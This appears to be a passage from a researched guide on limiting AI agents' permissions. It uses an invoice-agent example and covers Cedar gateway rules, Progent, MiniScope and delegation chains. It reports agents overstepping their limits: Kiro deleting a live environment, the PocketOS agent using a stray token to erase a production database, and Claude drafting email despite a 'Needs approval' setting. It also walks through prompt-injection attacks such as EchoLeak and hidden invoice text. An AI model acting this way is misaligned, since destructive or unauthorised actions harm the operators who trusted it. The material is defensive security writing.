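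Copilot never needed to exceed the employee's permissions. An attacker with no account at the company could use an employee's read access just by writing to them. Copilot could reach outsiders by displaying an answer, but someone reading a list of its tools might have missed this because it couldn't send email on its own.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the attack was possible, but not that any customer lost data. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes reportedly included options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some settings. Keeping those messages out makes Copilot less useful, since some questions depend on them.

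### The Kiro outage

An agent with a person's permissions can also cause trouble without an attacker. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage involving Kiro, its AI coding agent. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. AWS normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't need it in this case.

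Amazon replied that user error, not AI, caused the outage. It blamed a "misconfigured role" (a set of permissions that was set up wrongly) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

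Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder quotes the company as having said that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", which doesn't deny that an incident occurred.

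The argument continued in March, after more incidents at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it.

Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have deleted the system, but that doesn't show that the agent's choice was irrelevant. The role made the deletion possible, and if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose deletion to solve the problem. An engineer might have had the same role for years without considering deletion. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

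In both accounts the engineer's access was too broad, which is what matters most for permissions. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems, and that neither people nor AI tools should have so much access without review by a colleague. Amazon has since made such review mandatory for access to live systems. If a second approval was normal before the outage, as the Financial Times reported, it was a rule that doesn't carry over to an agent unless software enforces it.

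### Blame, and work with no user present

If the invoice agent pays a thief while impersonating the manager, the log shows only the manager's name. The manager then has trouble proving that the agent made the payment. A dishonest manager could also pay an accomplice and blame the agent. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so they can't later deny it, which is especially important for financial transactions. Delegation largely solves this problem if the payment service records both the manager's name and the agent's.

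Using a person's permissions makes the least sense when no person is involved. Suppose the company wants the agent to check for overdue bills every night at two. The company could store the manager's refresh token and run the job in the manager's name, but the manager hasn't asked for anything that night and isn't there to notice a mistake. The job would also stop when the manager left, even though the company would still need it. Because the check is the company's work, the agent needs permissions that don't depend on one employee's account.

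## Giving the agent its own identity with a fixed ceiling

The company can give the invoice agent a service identity with its own permission ceiling so that it can run at two in the morning. The agent then has the same permissions whether the clerk, the manager or the nightly job uses it.

### A service account and its key

The oldest way to give an agent its own identity is with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies have long used service accounts for jobs such as backups. For example, an administrator creates an account called "invoice-agent", gives it the permissions the company has chosen, and generates a key that the agent's software uses to log in.

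Like any API key, this key works for anyone who has a copy. It often stays valid until someone cancels it, and replacing it means finding every program that uses it, so people put it off. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations never change, share between agents or protect badly. A thief with the invoice agent's key could call the payment service directly, without prompt injection, and the log would show the agent as the caller.

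Some companies also run several agents on one service account. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* lists this as a common mistake because investigators struggle to tell which agent did what. The shared account also needs every permission any agent needs, so each agent gets the permissions of all the others.

### An identity the platform can prove

A program needs a secret to prove its identity, and a secret that a person has to install by hand tends to become another long-lived key. The platform that runs the program can avoid this because it can check for itself which program is making the request.

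SPIFFE is an open standard for identities of this kind. It uses the word "workload" for a piece of software that runs for a single purpose, and gives each workload a name that looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent`. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes software that puts the standard into practice, with a central server and a helper program on every machine. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

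1. An administrator enters the agent's name in the server's registry, along with the conditions a program must meet to receive that name, such as running on a particular machine.
2. When the agent's software starts, it asks the helper on its machine for an identity. It doesn't have to send a password or even its own name.
3. The helper examines the program that is asking and compares it with the conditions.
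4. If they match, the software receives a private key and a signed certificate, both of which expire soon. The software gets new ones automatically before then.

Google uses the same standard for agents on its cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, each agent's certificate lasts 24 hours and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. Google also ties the agent's access tokens to the certificate, a protection NIST recommends against stolen tokens.

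SPIFFE relies on the platform to stop programs on the same machine from stealing each other's credentials. Short-lived credentials protect the company against theft and forgotten copies, but not against prompt injection. The certificate proves only which software is running, and that doesn't change if the white text hijacks the invoice agent's model, so the agent keeps receiving new certificates.

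### Agent registries

A company with hundreds of agents may not know who created them or whether anyone still needs them, so cloud and identity providers now offer registries. AWS (2026) made its Agent Registry, a catalogue of a company's agents and tools with a process for approving new entries, generally available on 31 August. It can automatically detect agents that run on AgentCore, AWS's agent platform, but someone would presumably have to manually add an agent running on an employee's laptop.

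Microsoft has also released Entra Agent ID, which creates agent identities from templates and assigns each one a sponsor, a person responsible for it. If the sponsor changes jobs or leaves, the system can transfer the role to someone else. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announces that agent identities are generally available on its Agent Runtime service.

An agent can have a properly registered identity and still have far too much access. In Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), a tester found no restriction on giving agent identities powerful roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. These roles include Owner, which gives full control over the resources it covers. Microsoft blocks some other permissions for agents, but an administrator still has to set a low ceiling.

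### Writing the ceiling outside the model

Putting the $2,000 limit in the agent's standing instructions wouldn't enforce it, because the model receives those instructions in the same stream of text as the invoice. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises companies to treat the model as an untrusted actor for this reason. The limit has to be in software that the model's output can't change.

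AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* shows one way to do it. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks every tool call against rules written in Cedar, a language for permissions. The tutorial's rule allows refunds of less than $1,000, so the gateway lets a test refund of $500 through and refuses one of $2,000. A similar rule for the invoice agent might look like this:

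```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay_invoice",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"company-gateway"
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 2000
};
```

When the model requests a payment, the gateway compares the number in the "amount" field with 2,000. Nothing in an invoice can change how the gateway makes that comparison. The gateway also blocks any call that no rule permits, so the agent can't use a new tool until someone writes a rule that permits it.

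The rule puts no condition on "principal", so it covers every caller that reaches the gateway. In real use, the company would have the gateway check who is calling and would name the invoice agent in the rule. The tutorial skips the login check for simplicity, but AWS says to turn it on in production.

A gateway can limit only the calls that pass through it. If the agent's software also holds a key to the payment service, it can send a payment there directly and bypass the rule. The payment service should accept the agent's requests only from the gateway, or enforce the $2,000 limit itself. The agent also shouldn't have permission to edit the rule.

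Administrators can undo a ceiling too by giving the agent a broader role later. To guard against this, Google Cloud has a setting called a principal access boundary, which limits the resources an agent can reach no matter what other permissions it receives.

### A worst case that doesn't depend on the user

With a fixed ceiling, the company knows, before anyone uses the agent, the largest payment it can make. That limit stays the same even if the finance director starts using the agent.

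| Who starts the session | Largest payment with the user's permissions | Largest payment with the agent's own |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | None | $2,000 |
| Manager | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Nobody (nightly run) | $50,000, if the company stores the manager's credentials | $2,000 |

The payment log also names the agent instead of the manager. To keep the log reliable, AWS recommends a rule that stops agents from taking on roles meant for people. Without that rule, a misconfigured agent might take on the manager's role and also get the manager's limit.

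The nightly check for overdue bills also no longer depends on the manager's account.

### Why a limit per payment needs a daily total

The $2,000 limit applies to each payment, and the agent can make many. A thief who sends 30 fake invoices could collect $60,000, which is more than the manager could pay in a single payment.

The Cedar rule above can't prevent this. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, such rules can use only information about the caller and the inputs of the current call, so the gateway can't take the first 29 payments into account when it checks the thirtieth.

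AWS has since added "temporal policies", which take earlier calls into account. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS article, gives the example of an agent that gets stuck in a loop and makes dozens of trades. Each trade passes its own check, but together they exceed the firm's risk limit. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), another HKU SPACE repost, adds that permissions can shrink automatically once no person is engaged. The company could use something similar to give the nightly run a lower limit than the daytime sessions.

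AWS says these policies track actions within a session. The clerk, the manager and the nightly job may all have separate sessions, so the invoice agent needs a total across all of them. The simplest place to keep it is the payment service, which receives every payment.

Even a daily limit on total payments doesn't fully cap the worst-case loss, because the loss also depends on how long the fraud goes unnoticed. With a limit of $10,000 a day, a thief could take $100,000 in ten working days. The company can reduce that by lowering the limit or having someone check the payments more often. But a batch of fake invoices could use up a low limit and leave real suppliers waiting.

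The total also won't stop the agent from splitting bills. It could pay a $9,000 bill in five parts and stay within both limits. To prevent that, the payment service would have to add up payments for each invoice or supplier.

### Everyone who uses the agent can reach its ceiling

The clerk, who isn't allowed to pay bills, can now have the agent pay one for $1,900, because the payment service checks only the agent's permissions. The white text in the invoice can make the agent send the thief $2,000 in the clerk's session as well as the manager's.

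In effect, permission to use the agent becomes permission to do everything the agent can do. The company could restrict the agent to people authorized to make $2,000 payments themselves, but the clerk would then lose its help with reading invoices. It could instead set up two agents, one that reads invoices for the clerk and one that pays them for the manager, but it would then have two identities to manage. Microsoft recommends this kind of separation, with different roles or tools for reading and for making changes.

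Shared agents can reveal information in the same way. An article in The Hacker News describes a company of about 1,000 people whose marketing agent has broad access to customer data. A new employee with limited permissions asks the agent why customers are leaving, and its answer includes sensitive details about individual customers that the employee couldn't have opened, even though nothing was set up incorrectly. The article comes from Wing Security, which sells tools for monitoring agents, and doesn't name the company, so it explains the problem well but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

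The Five Eyes guidance uses two hypothetical examples, a procurement agent and a patching agent, to show two ways a high ceiling can cause harm. In the procurement example, the organisation gives the agent access to financial systems, email and contracts to save effort, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's tools can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

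The patching agent could delete the firewall logs on behalf of an employee outside the IT group because it had much more write access than it needed to install updates. The organisation could have prevented this by denying the agent access to the logs or by checking whether the employee was allowed to delete them. The second remedy might not help with the procurement agent, which works on its own, because there may be no employee whose permissions the system could check. The organisation would then have to lower the ceiling on the agent's own permissions.

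When many people share an agent, its log may also not show who started a task. An entry that reads "invoice-agent paid $1,900" could refer to a payment started by the clerk, the manager or the nightly job. Microsoft warns that investigations can stall because the logs record which tool an agent called but not who authorised it. AWS can issue a delegation token for agents with their own identity, which would identify that person. But if the payment service only recorded the clerk's name and didn't check the clerk's permissions, the clerk could still pay through the agent.

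### How ceilings rise

An agent's permission ceiling tends to rise over time. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first task only involves looking things up. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires permission to make changes. The team then grants broader access than the job requires instead of designing a new role.

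The invoice agent's permissions could grow in the same way. One regular supplier's bills reach $3,500, so the company raises the limit to $4,000. Then someone wants the agent to check expense claims against staff pay records, so an administrator gives it access to the records. Each change makes sense for one task but applies in every session. A stranger's email can now get the agent to open pay records, which the original ceiling did not allow.

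The pressure is mostly to raise the ceiling, because people complain when a low one makes their work fail, but nobody notices one that is too high until something goes wrong. A manager who can't use the agent for an $8,000 bill can pay it by hand, ask for a higher limit, or give the agent their own password. Sharing the password would bring back all the risks of impersonation.

Connecting more tools also raises the ceiling, even if each one looks harmless. An agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code can combine information from all of them and do things that nobody approved as a whole. Microsoft therefore advises companies to review all of an agent's permissions together. It also suggests keeping the permanent ceiling low and granting extra permissions for a single task that expire automatically, so that temporary access doesn't become permanent.

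### The PocketOS deletion

A ceiling on the agent's identity doesn't help if the agent finds a more powerful credential. This happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Deleting the volume required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task.

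PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The company didn't know that Railway would also accept it for deleting live data. The agent sent one request, which deleted the company's main database in nine seconds, along with the backups stored in the same volume. When people arrived to collect rental cars the next morning, the rental businesses had no record of their bookings.

The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Crane confirmed on the Monday that the missing data had been recovered.

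Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit its tokens to particular operations, environments or resources. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but conceded that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Those tokens restrict where someone can act, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that connect through OAuth, so PocketOS may not have had an ordinary way to create a token just for domains. Both sides agree that the token in this case had more access than the job required.

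Written instructions didn't prevent the deletion either. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, and the agent had used Railway's programming interface instead, so on a strict reading the rule didn't cover the deletion. A model's later explanation is also weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. But no software stopped the request, which supports Crane's conclusion that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

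Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers can now undo this kind of deletion for 48 hours. They could already undo deletions made through Railway's website, but the agent had bypassed that protection by calling the API directly.

The same thing could happen to the invoice agent. If it runs on the manager's laptop, where the manager has saved a login for the payment service, the agent's real limit is $50,000, whatever the rule for its own identity allows. The company should run the agent on a separate machine that holds no one else's credentials.

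## Combining the user's permissions, the agent's ceiling and the task

The clerk can't pay anyone through an agent that uses the clerk's permissions, and a stranger's email can't get more than $2,000 at a time out of an agent with its own ceiling. The company can have both protections if it checks every request against both limits. It can also add a limit for the task the agent is working on. A request then succeeds only if every limit allows it:

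effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task limit ∩ what the service offers

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets. Each set contains specific calls, such as "pay $1,840 to this account", so a limit can cover amounts and recipients as well as tools. If two limits set different maximum payments, the lower one applies.

This rule is older than AI agents. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* applies it to ordinary apps, which can do only what both the app and its user are permitted to do. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes a boundary that caps an account's permissions but grants none. An organisation can also set rules for all its accounts, and AWS then allows a request only if the account's permissions, the boundary and the organisation's rules all permit it.

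### The invoice agent under all four limits

Suppose one of the morning's bills is for $1,840, and the manager tells the agent to pay that bill and nothing else.

| Session | User may pay | Agent's ceiling | Task limit | What the agent can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk goes through the mail | Nothing | $2,000 per bill | None | Nothing |
| Manager goes through the mail | $50,000 | $2,000 per bill | None | $2,000 per bill, to any account |
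| Manager has one bill paid | $50,000 | $2,000 per bill | $1,840, to the supplier's recorded account | $1,840, to that account |

In the last row, the white text in the invoice can still hijack the model, but the payment to the thief's account fails. This works only if the permitted account number comes from a place the thief can't write to, such as the company's supplier records. If the software copies the number from the invoice, the task limit will authorize the payment to the thief.

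Each limit stops something the others let through. Without the check on the user, the clerk could get the agent to pay a $1,900 bill. Without the ceiling, anyone who wrote to the company could try to get $50,000 and the staff pay records whenever the manager went through the mail. Without the task limit, the thief could still get $2,000 in the manager's session.

Limiting what the payment service offers to programs protects the supplier records. The manager may have the right to change a supplier's bank account, but if the service offers that operation only on its website, no agent can change the recorded account and then pay it.

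The combined rule doesn't settle what the agent may do in its nightly job, which runs at 2 a.m. without a user. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires every agent to act under a user's delegation, which would make the job depend on someone's account again. The company could instead leave out the user's permissions for that job and lower the agent's ceiling, so that it can list overdue bills but not pay them.

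### Okta's salary test

The best-documented demonstration of the rule is a vendor's test of its own product. *An AI agent is not a service app* (June 2026), by the identity software company Okta, describes a finance server with three scopes: read your own salary, read everyone's, and change anyone's pay. Charlie, an engineer, had only the first. Alice, who plans compensation, had the first two, and Bob, in the finance chief's office, had all three. An assistant agent requested one scope for each of them, then two, then all three.

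Okta ran the test with two set-ups. In one, it registered the agent as a service app, the kind of identity that background programs use. The authorization server then issued every scope the agent requested. Three of the nine requests went beyond what the person could do:

| Request | Agent as a service app | Agent with its own identity, user also checked |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie's agent asks to read all salaries | Granted | Refused |
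| Charlie's agent asks to read all salaries and change pay | Granted | Refused |
| Alice's agent asks to change pay | Granted | Refused |

The service-app set-up and the safer set-up both used token exchange. In the safer one, the agent first gets a signed statement that names both the user and the agent, then trades it for an access token. The set-ups differed in whether the server compared the requested scopes with the user's permissions before issuing anything. The standard by Jones and colleagues lets a server apply such a check, so the test shows that a company can configure token exchange badly, not that token exchange is inherently unsafe.

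The tokens Okta published also show that naming the user in a token doesn't limit what the agent can access. The token that let Charlie's agent read every salary had Charlie's name in its subject field.

When Charlie's agent asked for his own salary and everyone else's together, the server in Okta's product refused the whole request. Strictly speaking, it didn't compute an overlap and grant the part he could have. This is safe, but an agent that asks for too much gets nothing, and the user may not know why.

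Bob's agent got all three scopes in both set-ups, because Bob has them. If an injection hijacked the agent in his session, the agent could change anyone's pay, and checking Bob's permissions wouldn't stop it. The company would need a lower ceiling for the agent or a limit for the task.

### Writing the task into the access request

Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension for narrower grants, can express a task limit. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define the format, which replaces a scope's short name with a structured description. Their main example happens to be a payment. Adapted to the $1,840 bill, it would look like this:

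```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "locations": ["https://payments.company.example"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "1840.00" },
  "creditorName": "Longtime Supplier Ltd",
  "creditorAccount": { "id": "account-on-file-0417" }
}
```

The authorization server shows the manager these details and, if the manager agrees, issues a token tied to them. The payment service then compares each request with what the manager approved. These fields don't limit how many times the agent can pay, so the service should also accept the token only once.

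The standard provides the format of the fields but not their contents, so the company's payment service has to define what they mean. As a result, there is no general way to tell whether one request is broader than another. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of a service where "write" access includes "read" access. Another service might treat them as separate, so a server can't safely treat a new request as narrower than an old one without the service's rules.

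The standard also gives an agent no way to look up what a valid request to an unfamiliar service contains. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for services to publish this information.

### Rules that change with the task

The company can also enforce a task limit in software that sits between the agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Progent*. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, much like the Cedar rule for the $2,000 ceiling, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. The rules change with the task, unlike a fixed ceiling. A language model writes the first set from the user's request alone, before the agent has read any outside text.

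Many tasks need more than the first set allows. In the main example, a user tells an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The first rules allow the agent only to search for Alice's email.
2. Her list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read mail and post messages. These add permissions, so someone has to approve them.
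3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the rule to messages for that name. This removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model that writes the rules, a rule for sending email would add a permission and need approval.

Ordinary software, not a language model, decides whether a change adds permissions. New rules take effect automatically only if the old rules already allowed every call that the new ones allow. A solver, a program that can prove or disprove logical statements, makes this comparison. Swapping one permission for another also counts as an addition. If the invoice agent read that a supplier's "bank details have changed", a rule with the new account number would need approval even though it dropped the old number.

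The system cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on banking, travel, chat and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every added permission automatically to imitate a careless user. The first set of rules, with no updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and the rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules. Only 6% of rule changes added permissions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

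The agents in the main tests ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was easy to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without the system and 0.5% with it. The gain for a current model is probably smaller in absolute terms, but the rules would still limit the damage from a successful attack.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent, objecting that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand and that a malicious tool result could cause an update to loosen the limits. The solver's check answers the second objection as long as the approver pays attention, but it doesn't fix an initial set of rules that was too broad. On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the model that wrote the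 rules allowed them.

A company can add fixed rules that apply to every task. Its "forbid" rules work as a ceiling because no task rule can override them. But its "allow" rules also take priority over the task's rules, so a broad rule allowing a tool would cancel the task's limit on that tool. The company should therefore put the $2,000 limit in a rule that forbids larger payments, not in one that allows smaller ones.

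### Computing the smallest set of scopes

Many services offer only scopes, and several scopes may allow the same call. In Google Calendar, an agent can make 24 of the 37 available calls with more than one scope. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, treat the choice as an optimization problem. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

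```
minimise      the sum of cost(v) · x(v) over all scopes v
subject to    for each planned call, the sum of x(v)
              over the scopes that allow it is at least 1
where         x(v) = 1 if the agent gets scope v, and 0 if not
```

The solver scores each scope by the number of different calls it allows and looks for the lowest total. Picking the narrowest scope for each call can give a higher total. Suppose the invoice agent needs to read an invoice and record a payment. One scope covers the reading and 9 other calls, another covers the recording and 9 others, and a third covers both and 10 others. Picking the narrowest scope for each call selects the first two, for a total of 20, while the solver picks the third, for a total of 12.

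The solver and the permission checks added 1% to 6% to the time the agent took. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the best set in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. They also compared the scopes that real products requested with those the products needed, and found six connectors with excess permissions across ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 kinds of call when its tools needed 32, and the excess let it change and delete email although its interface listed only reading.

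Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) gave six newer models a list of permission sets that were each sufficient for the task, and they picked one with no unnecessary permissions 99.0% of the time. That is an easier test, because the models didn't have to put the sets together themselves. Agents do worse when they choose their own tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents used a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

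Xu also found that there is often no single smallest set of permissions. For about 30% of tasks built from Microsoft's published permission tables, and 3.2% of those built from Google's, at least two sets would do the job and neither contained the other. For example, an agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two scopes. One allows 286 kinds of call, 144 of which change something. The other allows 565, of which only 61 do. MiniScope compares scopes by the number of calls they allow, so it would choose the first, though a company worried about deleted data might prefer the second. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to the person who approves the request.

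The solver also depends on the agent's plan. If an injection adds "delete this email" to the plan, the solver finds the smallest set of scopes that includes deletion, and only the user's refusal stops the deletion. The user gets no chance to refuse when the attack needs no new scope. Paying the thief takes the same "make payments" scope as paying the supplier, so MiniScope wouldn't stop the white-text attack. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their system's guarantees. For the invoice agent, MiniScope would work best for removing unneeded scopes, combined with a rule on the amount and the account.

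### What permission systems still lack

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users set permissions for agents, including Progent and MiniScope. They looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Each system had at least one, but none had all three. Eleven had formal rules, but nobody had proved that the software enforcing them was correct.

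Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those, including MiniScope, allow it only between sessions. With those two, if the manager notices something wrong halfway through the morning's mail, they would have to end the session to withdraw the permission.

Nearly all the systems protect a well-meaning user from outside text or from the agent's own errors. Michael and Roesner found only one that considers a malicious user. A company that uses one of the others to limit its agent's tasks therefore still needs a separate check on what the user may do.

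The two researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either asked for approval very often or let a language model decide, with little explanation. In the Claude chatbot, they set a permission to "Needs approval", but the agent created an email draft without asking, saying it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT asked before acting in its ordinary chat mode. In the mode where it operates a remote browser, however, it opened Gmail freely, and the researchers found no way to set permissions. These products change quickly, so a company should repeat such checks on the version it plans to use.

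### Handing work to another agent

The invoice agent might ask a second agent to look up a supplier's website and check that the business exists. The second agent will read text that anyone could have written, and it doesn't need to pay bills or open the company's mail. It should get only the overlap between the first agent's effective permissions and what the smaller job needs, so that permissions can shrink at each handover but never grow.

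Ibrahim and Li list several ways to narrow a delegation. It can cover only some actions or files, apply only under certain conditions, expire after a set time, or require approval from several people. It can also limit how many more times an agent may pass the work on. For the website check, the company could allow web access for five minutes and forbid further handovers.

They argue that a token is a poor place to store all this, because its contents stay fixed after the server issues it. Their system keeps an up-to-date record of who has delegated what to whom, and checks it whenever an agent requests something. An agent may open a file only if, at that moment, a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may open the file and it has an active session in the part of the organisation where the file belongs. If the person's delegation lasts an hour, the agent loses access when the hour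 ends, as does every agent further down the chain whose access depends on that delegation.

The system has no general way to determine whether one set of permissions is narrower than another. Ibrahim and Li leave each company to define "narrower" for its own services. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe the same gap for structured requests.

The first agent also shouldn't decide which permissions to pass on. In the coding system described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the first agent starts a second by outputting a job and the permissions requested for it. An attacker who controls the first agent through prompt injection could therefore request too many permissions for the second. To prevent this, the surrounding software sets a ceiling for the whole task before any agent reads the project's files, and second agents can get only permissions within that ceiling.

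Shi and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement in which a coordinating agent and six specialists, including one for banking and one for the web, shared one set of rules. The rules stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had worked without them. Shi and colleagues chose shared rules because all the agents served the same user. Separate rules would suit the invoice agent better, because shared rules let the agent that reads a stranger's website make the same payments as the agent that pays the bills.

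### Checking every call

Developers often control which tools an agent can see and then let it use them freely. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three widely used toolkits for building agents. By default, all three limited the list of tools but didn't check whether each call, with its actual inputs, was permitted. A developer who gives the invoice agent a payment tool this way lets it make any payment the tool can make.

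The check has to happen at the call because the amount and the account number don't exist before then. The company may also lower the manager's limit or close the clerk's account while the agent is still working, and a check at login would miss both changes. The access tokens in Okta's test stayed valid for an hour.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the company should limit what a call returns. If the agent needs to know whether a supplier has an unpaid bill, the service can answer that without returning the supplier's whole file, so the rest of the file never reaches the model and can't leak through it.

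An agent can hold permissions for too long even if every call is properly authorized. *CreepScope* (2026) treats authorization and how long permissions last as separate properties. Once the agent has paid the $1,840 bill, it no longer needs permission to pay it, and the next invoice it opens may contain an attack. The company should end that permission when the payment goes through, not when the session ends.

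### When a call returns new access

Some calls give the agent something that lets it do more, such as a password, a rented server or another agent. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a computer that can only read data. The price, seller and receipt are all correct, so the purchase passes every check, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential that gives the agent far more access than anyone intended.

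A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from gaining new access, because that access may be free. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that is allowed only one helper but signs up for four free ones under different names. Refunds don't solve the problem either, since an agent can return a purchase and keep the password that came with it.

Their remedy is to hold back whatever a call returns:

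1. Software outside the agent receives the new resource and stores it where the agent can't use it.
2. The software asks the provider what the resource can actually do, instead of relying on what the agent ordered.
3. It compares those powers with the task's limits, counting everything the agent has already acquired.
4. If they fit, the agent gets a reference that lets it use the resource through the software. It never sees the password itself.

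In Zhu and Wang's test of 18 cases, both legitimate requests went through, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a program without authorization. They wrote the cases themselves and ran them on a small local system, so the result shows that the design can work but not how well it would resist a determined attacker. Large cloud providers already apply part of the idea. AWS, for instance, requires separate permissions to start a server and to give it a particular role.

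For the invoice agent, the simplest rule is that it may never use a credential it finds or receives during its work. If software had enforced such a rule, it would have stopped the PocketOS agent, which used a token from an unrelated file.

### Where the combined rule falls short

The task limit is the hardest to get right. "Pay this $1,840 bill" is easy to turn into a rule, but "go through the morning's mail" isn't, because the amounts and account numbers are in text that outsiders wrote. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a manipulated request can also lead the software to set a broader task limit than the user intended.

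For bills, the company can avoid much of this problem by checking each invoice against a purchase order and the supplier's recorded account, neither of which a stranger can edit. Other work has no such records. If a customer sends an unusual complaint, the company must either accept a loose limit or have a person decide.

Many older systems, built for people and ordinary programs, accept only one identity per request. If the payment service is one of these, it can't check both the manager and the agent. A gateway in front of it can check both and then forward the request under a single login, as MiniScope does with the user's credentials. The payment service's log will then show only the manager, so the company has to keep the gateway's log as well. It also has to make sure that the agent can reach the service only through the gateway.

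Finally, an injected action can stay within every limit. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop an attacker who persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several that the user would accept. In the manager's general session, a fake bill for $1,900 passes the checks on the user, the agent and the service. Even with the strict limit on the $1,840 payment, the agent could pay the right amount to the right account for goods that a dishonest supplier never delivered.

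## Deciding which steps need a person's approval

A manager who saw the fake $1,900 bill before it was paid might remember that nobody had ordered anything. But the manager can't review every step the agent takes. NIST compares agents that ask too often to attackers who send someone one login prompt after another until the person approves one. The company therefore has to decide which steps are worth interrupting someone for.

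### What makes a step high-impact

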